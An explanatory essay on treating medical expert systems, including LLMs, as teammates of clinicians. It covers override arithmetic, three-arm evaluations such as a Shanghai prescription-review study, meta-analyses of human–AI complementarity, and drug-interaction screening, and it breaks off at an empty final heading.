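# Clinicians and medical expert systems as a team: how to design it and how to judge whether it works

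## What medical expert systems are and why some argue they should be teammates

A medical expert system is software that gives the kind of advice a specialist would give, such as which disease best explains a set of symptoms, which test to order next, or which drug to prescribe and at what dose. The name originally referred to programs into which engineers had entered a specialist's knowledge by hand, but it now also covers systems that use statistics or a language model. Clinical decision support is a broader term for any software that gives a clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or anyone else who treats patients) patient-specific advice or warnings at the point of decision. For example, an alert that appears when a doctor prescribes penicillin to someone with a recorded penicillin allergy is clinical decision support, but it doesn't offer specialist-level advice.

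Some medical expert systems only issue a score, diagnosis or warning, which the clinician can accept or reject. A system is a teammate if the clinician can also question, test and amend its advice before acting on it, however the software produces that advice. Calling it a teammate doesn't imply that the software has intentions or team spirit.

### From written rules to language models

Early systems, such as MYCIN in the 1970s, used rules that engineers got from specialists. For example, a particular finding combined with a particular laboratory result might count as some evidence for a certain organism. A doctor who doubted a conclusion could trace it back to the rules behind it. But writing down every rule took a lot of work, and specialists can't easily put everything they do into rules.

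Statistical systems replace the specialist's rules with frequencies from past patients. Suppose 1 patient in 100 with a given complaint has a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 99. In past records, an abnormal blood test is eight times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. An abnormal result therefore multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 99, a probability of about 7%. A second finding of the same strength would raise them to 64 to 99, or about 39%. But the second multiplication is only valid if the two findings are independent among people with the disease and also among people without it. Fever and a fast pulse tend to occur together, so a program that multiplies for both counts much of the same evidence twice.

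*Conceptual obstacles in computerized medical diagnosis* (1983) lists this problem of non-independent findings among the minor obstacles to a practical system, along with imprecise medical terms, wrong information entered into the computer, and a static picture of the patient's history. The paper's overall judgement that no program came even remotely close to an expert physician reflects the programs of its time. But a wrong entry in the record, or a record that isn't updated as the patient changes, can still mislead a program of any quality.

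Later statistical systems fit their own weights to large collections of example cases, a method known as machine learning. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text, are even less like rule-based systems. They can take in a discharge letter or a nurse's free-text note and answer a clinician's questions in ordinary language, but their answers are harder to trace to a source. A rule-based system can explain an answer by showing the chain of rules that produced it. An LLM asked for its reasons generates more text, which may not match the computation behind the answer.

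### The argument for a teammate

A comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, briefly makes the case for treating medical expert systems as teammates. It follows *A discussion of heroic responsibility*, an October 2014 post in which Swimmer963, a nurse, asked how far a nurse should hold herself responsible for what happens to a patient when other people have the formal authority. One commenter suggested that medical records should show how probable each symptom is under the current diagnosis, so that nurses could notice when the diagnosis didn't fit. Another asked why not go straight to a list of the most likely diagnoses, which software would update as symptoms and test results came in.

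A doctor in the thread objected that most cases are easy, that filling in forms for a machine would slow everyone down, and that supposedly smart systems had usually only added to the workload. The reply was that the software should read the existing record instead of requiring extra forms, and that doctors don't need its help with minor complaints like a runny nose. Another commenter worried about what would happen when the software returns "No diagnosis found" to a doctor who has long since stopped diagnosing for herself.

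The advocate of the system answered by describing a better one. It would always list conditions with their probabilities, rather than announce a single disease or return nothing. If no condition stood out, the top twenty might all fall between 2% and 6%. Such a list is still useful to a doctor, because it means that the evidence so far doesn't distinguish between them and that the next step is a test. The system would therefore also propose a sequence of tests, such as A, then B, then C if the result of B falls within a certain range.

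The doctor could then question the software's list of diagnoses. If she asked "What about disease Y?", the software would give the disease's probability and the reasons for it: two of the patient's symptoms keep it above zero, a negative result on test A holds it down, and test C would narrow it further. An "Explain" button would show how the software arrived at any number on the list. She could also change an input, such as replacing the patient's coughs with hiccups, and see how the probabilities changed. She could then accept one of the diagnoses, ignore them all or order more tests. The advocate expressly did not want the software to control patients' intravenous drips.

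The advocate was convinced by the example of a patient who has several vague symptoms and takes a dozen different drugs every day. A doctor cannot properly weigh all the probabilities and interactions in her head (twelve drugs already make 66 pairs), but an expert system can. The advocate concluded that such a system works better as a teammate than as a device that tells the doctor the answer.

This argument, together with the remarks around it, contains five separate claims:

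- The machine computes what people cannot.
- Clinicians know things that the record lacks.
- The two fail on different cases.
- Questioning the system exposes its errors.
- A doctor who passively receives answers loses the skill to produce them.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, so it's worth seeing how much the thread offers for each.

Nobody in the thread disputed the point about computation. The claim about clinicians' knowledge was discussed in the most detail, mainly by the doctor, who wrote that a diagnostician's mental picture of a patient is usually much more complete than any notes. The doctor knew hundreds of patients by personality as well as by symptoms, including those who exaggerate minor aches and those who seem barely troubled by serious injuries. Patients and their relatives misremember, and home carers report their own guess at the diagnosis as if it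 were an observation. Another commenter thought that software could close part of this gap by taking a history in conversation and checking it against other records, and that if a whole national health service used one system, every patient would always have a "doctor" with their full history. LLMs have since weakened one of the doctor's objections, which was that software would miss most of the relevant data unless it could read natural language. They can read the notes, but not what was left out of them, and few doctors will write in a chart that a patient exaggerates.

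The thread supports the claim that doctors and machines fail on different cases with three imagined examples. In the first, a programmer made a typing error in the list of symptoms for diphtheria. In the second, a nurse recorded the patient's hiccups as coughs. In the third, the patient is a professional athlete, whose resting pulse should be far below average. A doctor might quickly recognize any of these problems. The examples show that the errors can differ, but not that they usually do. If doctors and machines mostly fail on the same hard cases, combining them gains little.

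The same three failures are a fair test of whether questioning exposes errors, and each needs a different kind of question. The "Explain" button might reveal the diphtheria mistake if the doctor knows diphtheria well enough to spot a wrong symptom in the list. With the athlete, the explanation would show a slow pulse raising the probability of heart disease, and a doctor who has met the patient would discount it. Swapping coughs for hiccups shows how much the result depends on that entry, but only someone who already suspects the entry would try it. In all three cases, the features help very little unless the clinician brings some knowledge or doubt of her own.

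As for lost skill, the worry came from aviation, where, according to one commenter, automation had let some pilots forget how to fly.

### The replies: the right yardstick, and who should override

The sharpest reply to that worry came from the advocate of the teammate system, who argued that nothing is perfectly reliable. An automated system should therefore be judged by whether it is more reliable than human doctors. Airlines rely on autopilots and have a good safety record, and the advocate asked whether anyone was sure that the record would be better without them. This reasoning counts against keeping the doctor active for its own sake. If the software alone makes fewer mistakes than the software plus a doctor, the software alone is the better choice by this standard, whatever the effect on the doctor's skills.

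Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a system or person catches. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that the system or person correctly clears. An override is a clinician's decision not to follow the system's advice or warning.

In a made-up example, 100 patients each take several medicines, and 20 of them are on a harmful combination. The software warns about 16 of the 20, so its sensitivity is 80%, and correctly passes 72 of the other 80, so its specificity is 90%. It is right about 88 patients. A doctor then reviews the 24 warnings and overrides nine, of which six were false alarms and three were real. Together, the doctor and the software are right about 91 patients. Specificity has risen to 97.5%, but sensitivity has dropped to 65%, and seven patients now go home with a harmful combination, compared with four under the software alone. Whether that is an improvement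 depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless warning.

Another commenter also saw overrides as the weak point of the whole idea. This person claimed that statistical formulas had matched human experts for about fifty years, using around four measurements, but that doctors hadn't adopted them. According to the commenter, a doctor had already formed her own diagnosis by the time she had gathered the measurements, and typing them in for a few extra percentage points of accuracy seldom seemed worth the trouble. Doctors also disliked being turned from diagnosticians into technicians, and they wanted to be able to override the formula in case it left out something that mattered.

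The trouble with the power to override is partly arithmetic. Suppose that the doctor in the example would have been right about 82 of the 100 patients without the software, that the software is right about 88, and that they disagree about 18. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the software must be right in 12 of those disagreements and the doctor in 6. If she overrides it every time they disagree, she is back at 82. If she overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, she can expect about 85, which is still worse than never overriding it. She beats the software only if more than half of her overrides are correct, although she is right in just a third of the disagreements. She therefore has to be good at telling when she is right and the software is wrong, and the commenter thought people are not very good at that.

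If the commenter is right, letting the doctor reject advice doesn't by itself make the team better than the software alone, and may make it worse. The teammate argument then depends heavily on whether asking the system why, or trying a different input, helps the doctor tell her good overrides from her bad ones. The thread contains no measurements that would settle this. It does include a less flattering explanation for the idea's appeal, which is that doctors dislike becoming technicians and more easily accept a system that consults them. That could be true even if consulting them did nothing for patients.

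The advocate had admitted that an "intelligently designed" system might be a stretch. A commenter who was a mechanical engineer responded that amateurs should not attempt user interfaces or automated diagnosis, and that the possible mistakes are too many and too subtle to foresee just by thinking about them.

### The people closest to the patient

The engineer cared less about the details of the automation than about whether people like Swimmer963 would have a part in the decision. A nurse at the bedside has a much better view of a particular patient than a doctor who reads the chart once a day or a programmer whose software will process huge numbers of charts, and any system should make use of that. The thread discussed a recent example, Thomas Eric Duncan, who fell ill with Ebola in the United States in 2014 after arriving from Liberia, and whom a hospital at first misdiagnosed. One commenter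 concluded that doctors need to be able to see nurses' observations more easily. Someone also remarked that a simple automatic flag for patients with both "from Liberia" and a temperature of 103 °F in their records might have saved him and prevented two further infections, which is plausible but speculative.

This means the system would have to be a teammate to nurses as well as doctors. The advocate pictured one doctor working with one machine, but the nurse is best placed to notice that the coughs are really hiccups, and she may not have access to the screen where she could ask the system about it. The thread also included a low-technology remedy, which is for a nurse who doubts a diagnosis to ask the doctor what she should expect to see, and not see, if it is correct. Software that lists probabilities could give her the same information directly, which was roughly the suggestion that started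 the exchange.

### An official version

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency, has since taken up the idea in an issue brief on diagnosis. Earlier definitions of team-based care, including one in a 2012 Institute of Medicine report, described two or more health providers working with patients and their caregivers. According to the brief, the usual definitions count only humans as members and treat technology as an ancillary tool. AHRQ instead views AI as "a member of the diagnostic team" and wants three-way exchanges among patient, clinician and machine.

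Its opening case shows why the patient should be part of the team. Ms. Hopkins is 72 and has high blood pressure, and her smart watch has alerted her to an abnormal heart rhythm three times in a month. She didn't call the office because she felt fine and doesn't trust a watch to diagnose heart problems. Her electrocardiogram at the visit is normal, but a single tracing can't rule out a rhythm that comes and goes. Her older sister has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and Ms. Hopkins wants to know whether she needs more tests. The watch provides the alerts, Ms. Hopkins can report her family history and lack of symptoms, and the clinician has the electrocardiogram, but none of these is enough to answer her question alone.

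AHRQ also claims more for AI than the LessWrong commenters did. In its brief, AHRQ describes AI as capable of understanding, reasoning, relating and collaborating, whereas the teammate argument only requires a system that a clinician can question and, if necessary, reject. The approved products mentioned in the brief have the narrower job of detecting breast cancer on mammograms, skin cancer on clinical images and diabetic eye disease on photographs of the retina. A program can do that job well without being able to answer questions. AHRQ acknowledges that the place of AI in the diagnostic team still needs better definition, including which responsibilities fall to the clinician and which to the patient.

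## How to tell whether the team does better than the clinician or the machine alone

A trial that only compares doctors with and without a diagnostic program can't show whether the team does better than the program alone. Suppose a hospital's doctors are right in 82% of cases without the program and 87% with it, while the program alone is right in 90% of the same cases. Using the program improves the doctors' accuracy by five percentage points, but the team is still three points less accurate than the program alone.

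A fair test compares the clinician alone, the machine alone, and the two as a team. All three must be tested on the same cases, or on cases drawn at random from the same pool, and the judges must apply the same standard to each.

The hospital in the example has weak complementarity, which means the team does better than the clinician alone but not better than the machine alone. Strong complementarity means the team does better than both. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) uses "complementarity" only for the strong kind, on the grounds that otherwise one could rely on people alone or on AI alone. Weak complementarity can occur only when the machine is better than the clinician, because otherwise any team that beat the clinician would also beat the machine.

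A machine-alone arm shows a hospital whether its clinicians' changes to the machine's answers are helping. That is useful even though no hospital is going to let a program prescribe unsupervised and the law may forbid it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, accept that comparing the team with the human alone makes sense where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, but that comparison doesn't show whether the clinicians' changes help. The machine-alone arm also takes little extra work. If the software stores its answer before the clinician sees it, the evaluators can score both the stored answer and the final one, and they get two arms from one set of cases. The clinician-alone arm takes more work, since somebody has to go through cases without the software.

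### The arithmetic of overriding

The team's score follows from the machine's score and the clinician's overrides. When she accepts the machine's answer, right or wrong, the team's answer is the same as the machine's and nothing changes. The score only moves when she overrides. If she replaces a wrong answer with the right one, the team gains a case, and if she replaces a right answer with a wrong one, it loses a case. (Swapping one wrong diagnosis for another leaves the score where it was.) So:

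team's gain over the machine = (machine errors corrected − correct answers overturned) ÷ all cases

If a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a clinician corrects 60 of its 100 errors but overturns 90 of its correct answers, the team is right in 900 + 60 − 90 = 870 cases, or 87%. That is three percentage points worse than the machine alone. A second clinician who also corrects 60 errors but overturns only 45 correct answers would be right in 915 cases with the machine, or 91.5%. If each clinician would have scored 82% without the machine, the first team shows weak complementarity because it does better than the clinician alone but not the machine, and the second shows strong complementarity because it does better than both.

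The first clinician is fairly good at spotting the machine's mistakes. She overrides 60% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. But the machine gives nine right answers for each wrong one, so she overrides nine right answers for every six wrong ones, and her overrides do more harm than good.

The team breaks even with the machine alone when the clinician overturns as many correct answers as they correct errors. A clinician who corrects 60 errors therefore breaks even by overturning 60 of the 900 correct answers, or 6.7%. That percentage falls quickly as the machine improves. The table varies only the machine's accuracy and assumes the clinician always corrects 60% of its errors.

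| Machine alone | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct answers she can overturn before the team falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right | 300 | 180 | 180 of 700 (25.7%) |
| 90% right | 100 | 60 | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |
| 98% right | 20 | 12 | 12 of 980 (1.2%) |

She can be wrong about a quarter of the 70% machine's correct answers and still do no harm, but with the 98% machine she has to leave almost every correct answer alone while catching most of the few errors. A team with strong complementarity can therefore lose it after a software update, even if the clinicians behave as before.

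### Meehl's broken leg

The classic argument about when to override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula for the same outcomes, such as how well students would do or whether prisoners on parole would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. The claim in the LessWrong thread that simple formulas had matched experts for decades probably comes from this tradition.

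Meehl also described a case in which anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. The formula's makers left out broken legs because they are so rare, so one should bet that he'll stay at home.

The example is convincing because there is no doubt about the fact and almost no doubt about what it implies for the evening. Most of a clinician's reasons for overriding are weaker. On a yes-or-no question, an override only helps if the new fact brings the machine's chance of being right below 50%. Suppose a program is right for 90% of patients in general but only 75% of those who exaggerate their symptoms, and a doctor recognizes that her patient is one of them. The program is two and a half times as likely to be wrong about this patient as about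 the average one, but if she overrides it for that reason alone, she will still be wrong three times out of four. She should instead ask more questions or order a test.

Meehl worried that clinicians who are allowed to make exceptions will see broken legs everywhere. The athlete with the naturally slow pulse, from the LessWrong thread, is a good example of a real broken leg, at least if nobody has entered his profession in the record. When LLMs read the notes, the remaining broken legs are mostly facts that were never written down or were written down wrongly.

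### Three arms in a Shanghai pharmacy

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, report enough detail to apply the override rule to a real team. They sampled 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Shanghai teaching hospital. Two supervising pharmacists, who hadn't seen the experiment's results, judged each prescription, and a deputy chief pharmacist settled their disagreements. The three pharmacists found 62 faulty prescriptions. Most contained a drug that didn't suit the recorded diagnosis, 11 had a wrong dose, and 5 duplicated a treatment.

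The machine was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small LLM that the researchers ran on the hospital's own server. For each drug on a prescription, the software looked up the package insert and gave the model the relevant passages. When the model flagged a prescription, the pharmacist saw the supposed problem, the supporting text from the insert and a recommended action. She could accept, revise or dismiss the flag, or add a problem the model hadn't flagged. The two reviewing pharmacists had one to two years' experience. Each reviewed one half of the prescriptions unaided and the other half with the model, two weeks apart.

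| | Faulty prescriptions caught (of 62) | Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged (of 151) | Right overall (of 213) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 | 176 (82.6%) |
| Model alone | 62 | 15 | 198 (93.0%) |
| Team | 61 | 5 | 207 (97.2%) |

The team did better than either the pharmacists or the model alone, so this is strong complementarity. The model raised 77 flags and the pharmacists overrode 11 of them. Ten of those overrides were right and one was wrong, so the gain over the model was (10 − 1) ÷ 213, or 4.2 percentage points, from 93.0% to 97.2%. If each override had been equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. However, the result is based on only eleven decisions by two people.

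Pharmacists who scored 82.6% on their own could improve a model that scored 93% because the model's mistakes were all false flags, which the pharmacists were at least as good at avoiding. Unaided, the pharmacists missed 28 of the 62 faulty prescriptions, while the model missed none. On the 151 sound prescriptions, however, the pharmacists raised 9 false flags and the model raised 15. Each of the model's flags also came with a passage that the pharmacists could check.

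Half the purpose of a human check is to catch what the model misses. The study couldn't test this because the model didn't miss any faulty prescriptions. A pharmacist who didn't look at the 136 prescriptions that the model passed would have got the same score. The average review took 1.12 minutes with the model and 2.33 without it. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may come to rely on the flags and look too little at everything else. They recommend periodic audits of prescriptions that the model didn't flag.

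Here too, whether the team does better than the model alone depends on how much worse one thinks a missed fault is than a needless query. The pharmacists removed ten of the model's false flags but let one faulty prescription through, so anyone who thinks a missed fault is more than ten times as bad should prefer the model alone. Many people would think so if the fault were a lethal overdose, but few would if the drug merely didn't match the recorded diagnosis.

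The expert judgements weren't perfect either. When the panel re-examined prescriptions that it had passed but someone in the experiment had flagged, it found three more faulty ones. The panel was no longer blinded by then, so this second review is weaker evidence. Counting the three adds three cases to both scores, raising the team's to 98.6% and the model's alone to 94.4%, so the gain from the overrides stays at nine cases.

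The results may not carry over to other pharmacies or to harder prescriptions. The pharmacists were juniors, and more experienced ones would probably have missed fewer faults on their own. The sample also had a high rate of faulty prescriptions (29%). In this sample, 80% of the model's flags were real problems (its positive predictive value), but Liu and colleagues calculate that this would fall to about 53% if 10% of prescriptions were faulty and to 35% if 5% were.

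More important for the teammate argument, the median prescription contained two drugs, and none of the 213 contained a clinically significant drug interaction. The model saw each prescription without the patient's other medicines, allergies or kidney function. So the study didn't test the model on patients taking a dozen drugs, like the one who convinced the advocate on LessWrong. The results hint that the model may do worse with such patients. Senior pharmacists checked its statements for hallucinations, defined as claims that contradicted the package insert or established guidance. They found them in 42 prescriptions when the model worked from memory and in 10 when it had the inserts. Eight of those 10 involved errors about drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs.

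### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together. The subjects included doctors, students and people doing online piecework, and many of the tasks were outside medicine. The researchers took 370 effect sizes from these experiments and expressed each as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples, and it puts accuracy, error rates and quality scores on one scale.

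The teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but somewhat worse than whichever was better in each experiment, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So the average team had weak complementarity. The second comparison is slightly biased against the teams, because choosing the better of two measured scores after the fact favors scores raised by luck, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

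The average covers two opposite results. When the people were better than the AI, the team beat them both, with g = 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it, with g = −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same kind of participants and the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each:

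| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling birds apart in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People's overrides gained a net 17 correct answers per 100 on the birds but lost a net four on the hotel reviews, where people did little better than guessing. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. A more mechanical reason is that in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so she could always fall back on her own answer. If she is better than the machine, falling back keeps the team level with its better member, but if the machine is better, each fallback lowers the team's expected performance.

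This pattern counts against the teammate argument, because it suggests that the team falls behind the machine just when the machine becomes good. But the pattern doesn't always hold. In Shanghai, the machine did better than the pharmacists overall, yet the team still improved on it because the pharmacists did reasonably well on the cases it got wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know which kinds of case its clinicians still judge better than the software, and whether they can recognize those cases when they see them.

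Gonzalez and colleagues offer a way to look for such cases. They divide a team's work into reasoning, memory and attention, and ask which partner should do what within each. Their framework is a synthesis of earlier research, not a new test. Machines can store and retrieve far more than people and don't tire of routine checking, but they can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar cases and can't bear responsibility. People know things from experience that no database contains and can reflect on whether an answer makes sense, but they miss routine errors when tired. In the Shanghai pharmacy, the model handled memory (storing the package inserts) and most of the attention (checking every prescription), while the pharmacists judged the flags.

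That is close to a real division of labour, which few researchers had tried. In most of the decision tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The effect in those three was slightly positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative or positive.

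The kind of task mattered too. When people chose among fixed options, as in most diagnosis, the team did worse on average than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the team did better on average (g = 0.19), but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing an explanation or a confidence level with the AI's answer made no significant difference on average, so these results don't support the idea that an "Explain" button will help clinicians tell when to override the AI.

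The average result for the comparison with the better partner can't predict how one particular team will do, because nearly 98% of the variation in that comparison reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The search also ended in mid-2023, before most of the research on clinicians working with LLMs. The reason for running three arms still applies. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparisons between the team and the human alone, where studies seemed more likely to be published if the team did better, but found no such signs in the comparison with the better partner.

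### The record in health care

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?* (Liu, Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 52 medical studies, by a different group from the Shanghai study. According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), it found that weak complementarity is common and strong complementarity is rare. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) likewise reports that teams beat both partners less often than expected. It also reports that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case on to the other. The results in medicine therefore look much like those in the wider collection of experiments, even though clinicians are experts and many participants in those experiments weren't.

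*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 121 (86%) reported positive findings, which could mean higher accuracy, faster work or simply that users accepted the system. The studies usually compared the team with human-only practice. Strong and colleagues caution against reading the 86% as an estimate of how well such teams work.

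Diagnosis is the best-studied area in the same review, with 88 studies. Of these, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of the 67 also reported how the AI did alone. Readers of the other 31 can't tell weak complementarity from strong. A hospital relying on one of those studies might adopt a team that does worse than its AI alone, like the one at the start of this section.

Studies that test the LLM alone, as well as clinicians with and without it, give mixed results. In their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

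*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a small study, compares decisions on five clinical cases. Physicians alone averaged 28.97 points for quality, the AI alone 33.80 and the two together 33.62. The team did much better than the physicians alone, but not measurably better than the AI alone.

The other study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, concerns explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of each text. An estimated 53.3% of ratings for the AI's own texts were 4 or higher, compared with 64.6% for physicians' texts and 85.4% for AI drafts that a physician had revised. This is strong complementarity by a wide margin, and it occurred in a writing task, as the earlier experiments would suggest. This could be because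 a physician can fix one bad sentence in a draft and keep the rest, whereas a doctor who is told "pneumonia" or "not pneumonia" can only accept or reject the whole answer. But the ratings came from colleagues in made-up scenarios, so they don't show that families understood the explanations better.

### Who is on the team

Many of these studies describe their subject as "teaming", a word that can cover quite different arrangements. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human–AI teaming and related collaboration in full to see what each had studied. Based on their titles, abstracts and similar information, 74 had looked like direct evidence on people working with AI, but only 38 still did after the full reading. Of the other 36, some were reviews or theory, others could explain a mechanism but gave no direct evidence of the arrangement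 in question, and eight didn't describe the arrangement clearly enough to classify.

The audit also found 27 papers about one person with one AI, 14 of which used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their outcomes or claims. Shi and colleagues contrast two medical studies to show why this matters. In one, endoscopists looked at videos of lesions with and without AI advice. This can show whether a doctor makes good use of advice, which is what the override rule measures. In the other, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Only this second study can show whether people speak up to one another, or whether what the nurse knows reaches the doctor. A vendor therefore can't cite the endoscopy study as proof that AI improves clinical teamwork.

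Shi and colleagues chose their 86 papers to cover many different arrangements, so the counts don't show how common the problem is in the field. Only 20 of the papers specified who could see the AI's output, which is still worth checking in any study that a hospital relies on. On a ward, who sees the output determines who can override it. If only the doctor sees it, a study's override count will not include corrections that a nurse could have made.

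## Dividing the work when a patient takes many medicines

The patient who convinced the advocate on LessWrong takes a dozen medicines. Doctors call taking many medicines at once polypharmacy, and often define it as five or more. A drug interaction occurs when one medicine changes the effect of another.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of medicines. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n medicines, so five medicines make 10 pairs and twelve make 66. A thirteenth medicine adds twelve more pairs, one with each of the others. Three medicines together can also cause problems that no two of them would cause, and twelve medicines make 220 groups of three. In total, twelve medicines make 2¹² − 12 − 1 = 4,083 groups of two or more.

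Most of these combinations are harmless, but someone has to check them to find the ones that aren't. At ten seconds each, checking the 66 pairs would take 11 minutes, and checking all 4,083 combinations would take more than 11 hours.

### How medicines interact

Some interactions change how much of a drug is in the body. The liver breaks down many drugs with a family of enzymes called cytochrome P450. One of these enzymes, CYP3A4, handles a large share of those drugs, including simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Itraconazole, which treats fungal infections, blocks CYP3A4, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and can damage the muscles. The antibiotic rifampicin makes the body produce more CYP3A4, which lowers the level of cyclosporine in the blood, so a transplant patient who takes both drugs may lose cyclosporine's protection against rejection.

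In other interactions, the amount of each drug in the body stays the same, but the drugs' effects add up or cancel out. Sildenafil (Viagra) and the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate both widen blood vessels, and together they can lower blood pressure dangerously.

Effects can also add up across three drugs. A woman might take an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic for high blood pressure, then buy ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her kidneys need pressure to filter blood, and the diuretic reduces the volume of blood reaching them. The kidneys can normally keep the pressure up by widening the small vessels that lead into the filter and narrowing those that lead out. But ibuprofen interferes with the widening and the ACE inhibitor with the narrowing, so her kidneys lose both ways of compensating.

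Lapi and colleagues tested this in a 2013 study of nearly half a million British patients on blood-pressure drugs. Patients who took two kinds of blood-pressure drug with an anti-inflammatory painkiller had a 31% higher rate of acute kidney injury, and an 82% higher rate in the first 30 days. Adding the painkiller to only one of the blood-pressure drugs showed no increase overall. The injury was rare, and because the study was observational, the patients who took painkillers may have differed in other ways. Still, a program that checks these drugs two at a time could miss the problem even if its information about every pair were correct.

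### What happens as the list grows

*Pharmacist recognition of potential drug interactions* (Weideman, 1999) measured how quickly people start to miss interactions as medication lists get longer. Staff pharmacists at a US Veterans Affairs medical center and pharmacy students about to graduate each received fifteen made-up medication lists, all built from the same 16 drugs. They had an hour to identify the pairs that interact. The correct answers were the pairs that a screening program rated as moderate or major interactions.

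| Drugs on each list | Number of lists | Pairs to check in all | Interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 66% |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 34% |
| 8 | 2 | 56 | 20% |
| 16 | 1 | 120 | 17% |

Nobody found every interaction in the lists of 8 or 16 drugs. If the hour covered all fifteen lists, it left about 17 seconds for each of the 208 pairs.

As the lists got longer, people also wrongly reported fewer harmless pairs as interactions (false positives). If long lists had simply confused them, we would expect at least as many false positives as before. Weideman attributed the pattern mainly to people becoming less inclined to report interactions at all, although there was some evidence that they also became less accurate.

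A made-up pharmacist shows how this can happen. She recognizes 66% of real interactions when she looks at a pair, and wrongly flags 20% of harmless pairs. On the 16-drug list she only gets round to a quarter of the pairs, but judges those exactly as well as before. She will find about 17% of the interactions and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless pairs. Her knowledge hasn't changed at all. (She might instead have looked at every pair and reported only those she was surest of, which would also lower both numbers.)

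A pharmacist's review that finds no problems offers some reassurance when a patient takes two drugs, but hardly any when the patient takes sixteen. More training helps, since years of pharmacy education was the only personal characteristic that correlated strongly with accuracy, but it didn't bring anyone close to a complete search. Weideman recommended that pharmacists use software, but the experiment couldn't test that advice because the answers it counted as correct came from software.

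### What prescribers know about a pair

Surveys of prescribers' knowledge name each pair of drugs and ask only whether a patient can take both, so prescribers don't have to find the pairs themselves. Even so, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *Assessment of Physician's Knowledge of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* that prescribers in a US postal survey by Ko and colleagues classified only 42.7% of the combinations correctly. In Yuan and colleagues' own similar survey, 618 physicians in Shanghai averaged 6.7 correct answers out of 20, or 33.4%.

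The Shanghai physicians could answer that the drugs don't interact, that a patient may take both with monitoring, that the combination is contraindicated (the patient shouldn't take both), or that they weren't sure. For every pair in the published results, 54% to 64% chose monitoring. That was the right answer for eight of the 20 pairs, so choosing it every time would have scored 40%, which is above the physicians' average, although Yuan and colleagues discarded questionnaires that gave the same answer throughout. On six contraindicated pairs, only 15.1% of answers were right, and 60.2% recommended monitoring. Most of these physicians seem to have suspected an interaction without knowing how serious it was.

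A more recent study, *Assessment of Knowledge and Attitudes Toward Potential Drug–Drug and Drug–Food Interactions* (Mitku, Anagaw and colleagues, 2026), tested 325 staff at a hospital in Gondar, Ethiopia, and rated 30.5% of them as having good knowledge of drug interactions. In Gondar, 20.6% knew that simvastatin and itraconazole are contraindicated together, close to the 18.3% in Shanghai. But 54.8% in Gondar thought the two drugs don't interact, compared with 10.0% of the Shanghai physicians. The share of right answers is therefore a poor guide to how much danger patients are in, because a doctor who wrongly chooses monitoring may still catch the muscle damage early, while one who sees no interaction won't look for it.

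The Gondar survey included nurses and pharmacists, as did a smaller Saudi survey, Abougalambou and Alenezi (2023), *Knowledge and information sources of potential drug–drug interactions of healthcare professionals*, in which 135 staff averaged 5 right answers out of 15. Respondents in these surveys were supposed to answer without reference works, so the scores reflect memory. A clinician at work can look up a pair of drugs if she thinks to check it, but Weideman's results suggest that she often won't think to when the list is long.

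### What the databases leave out

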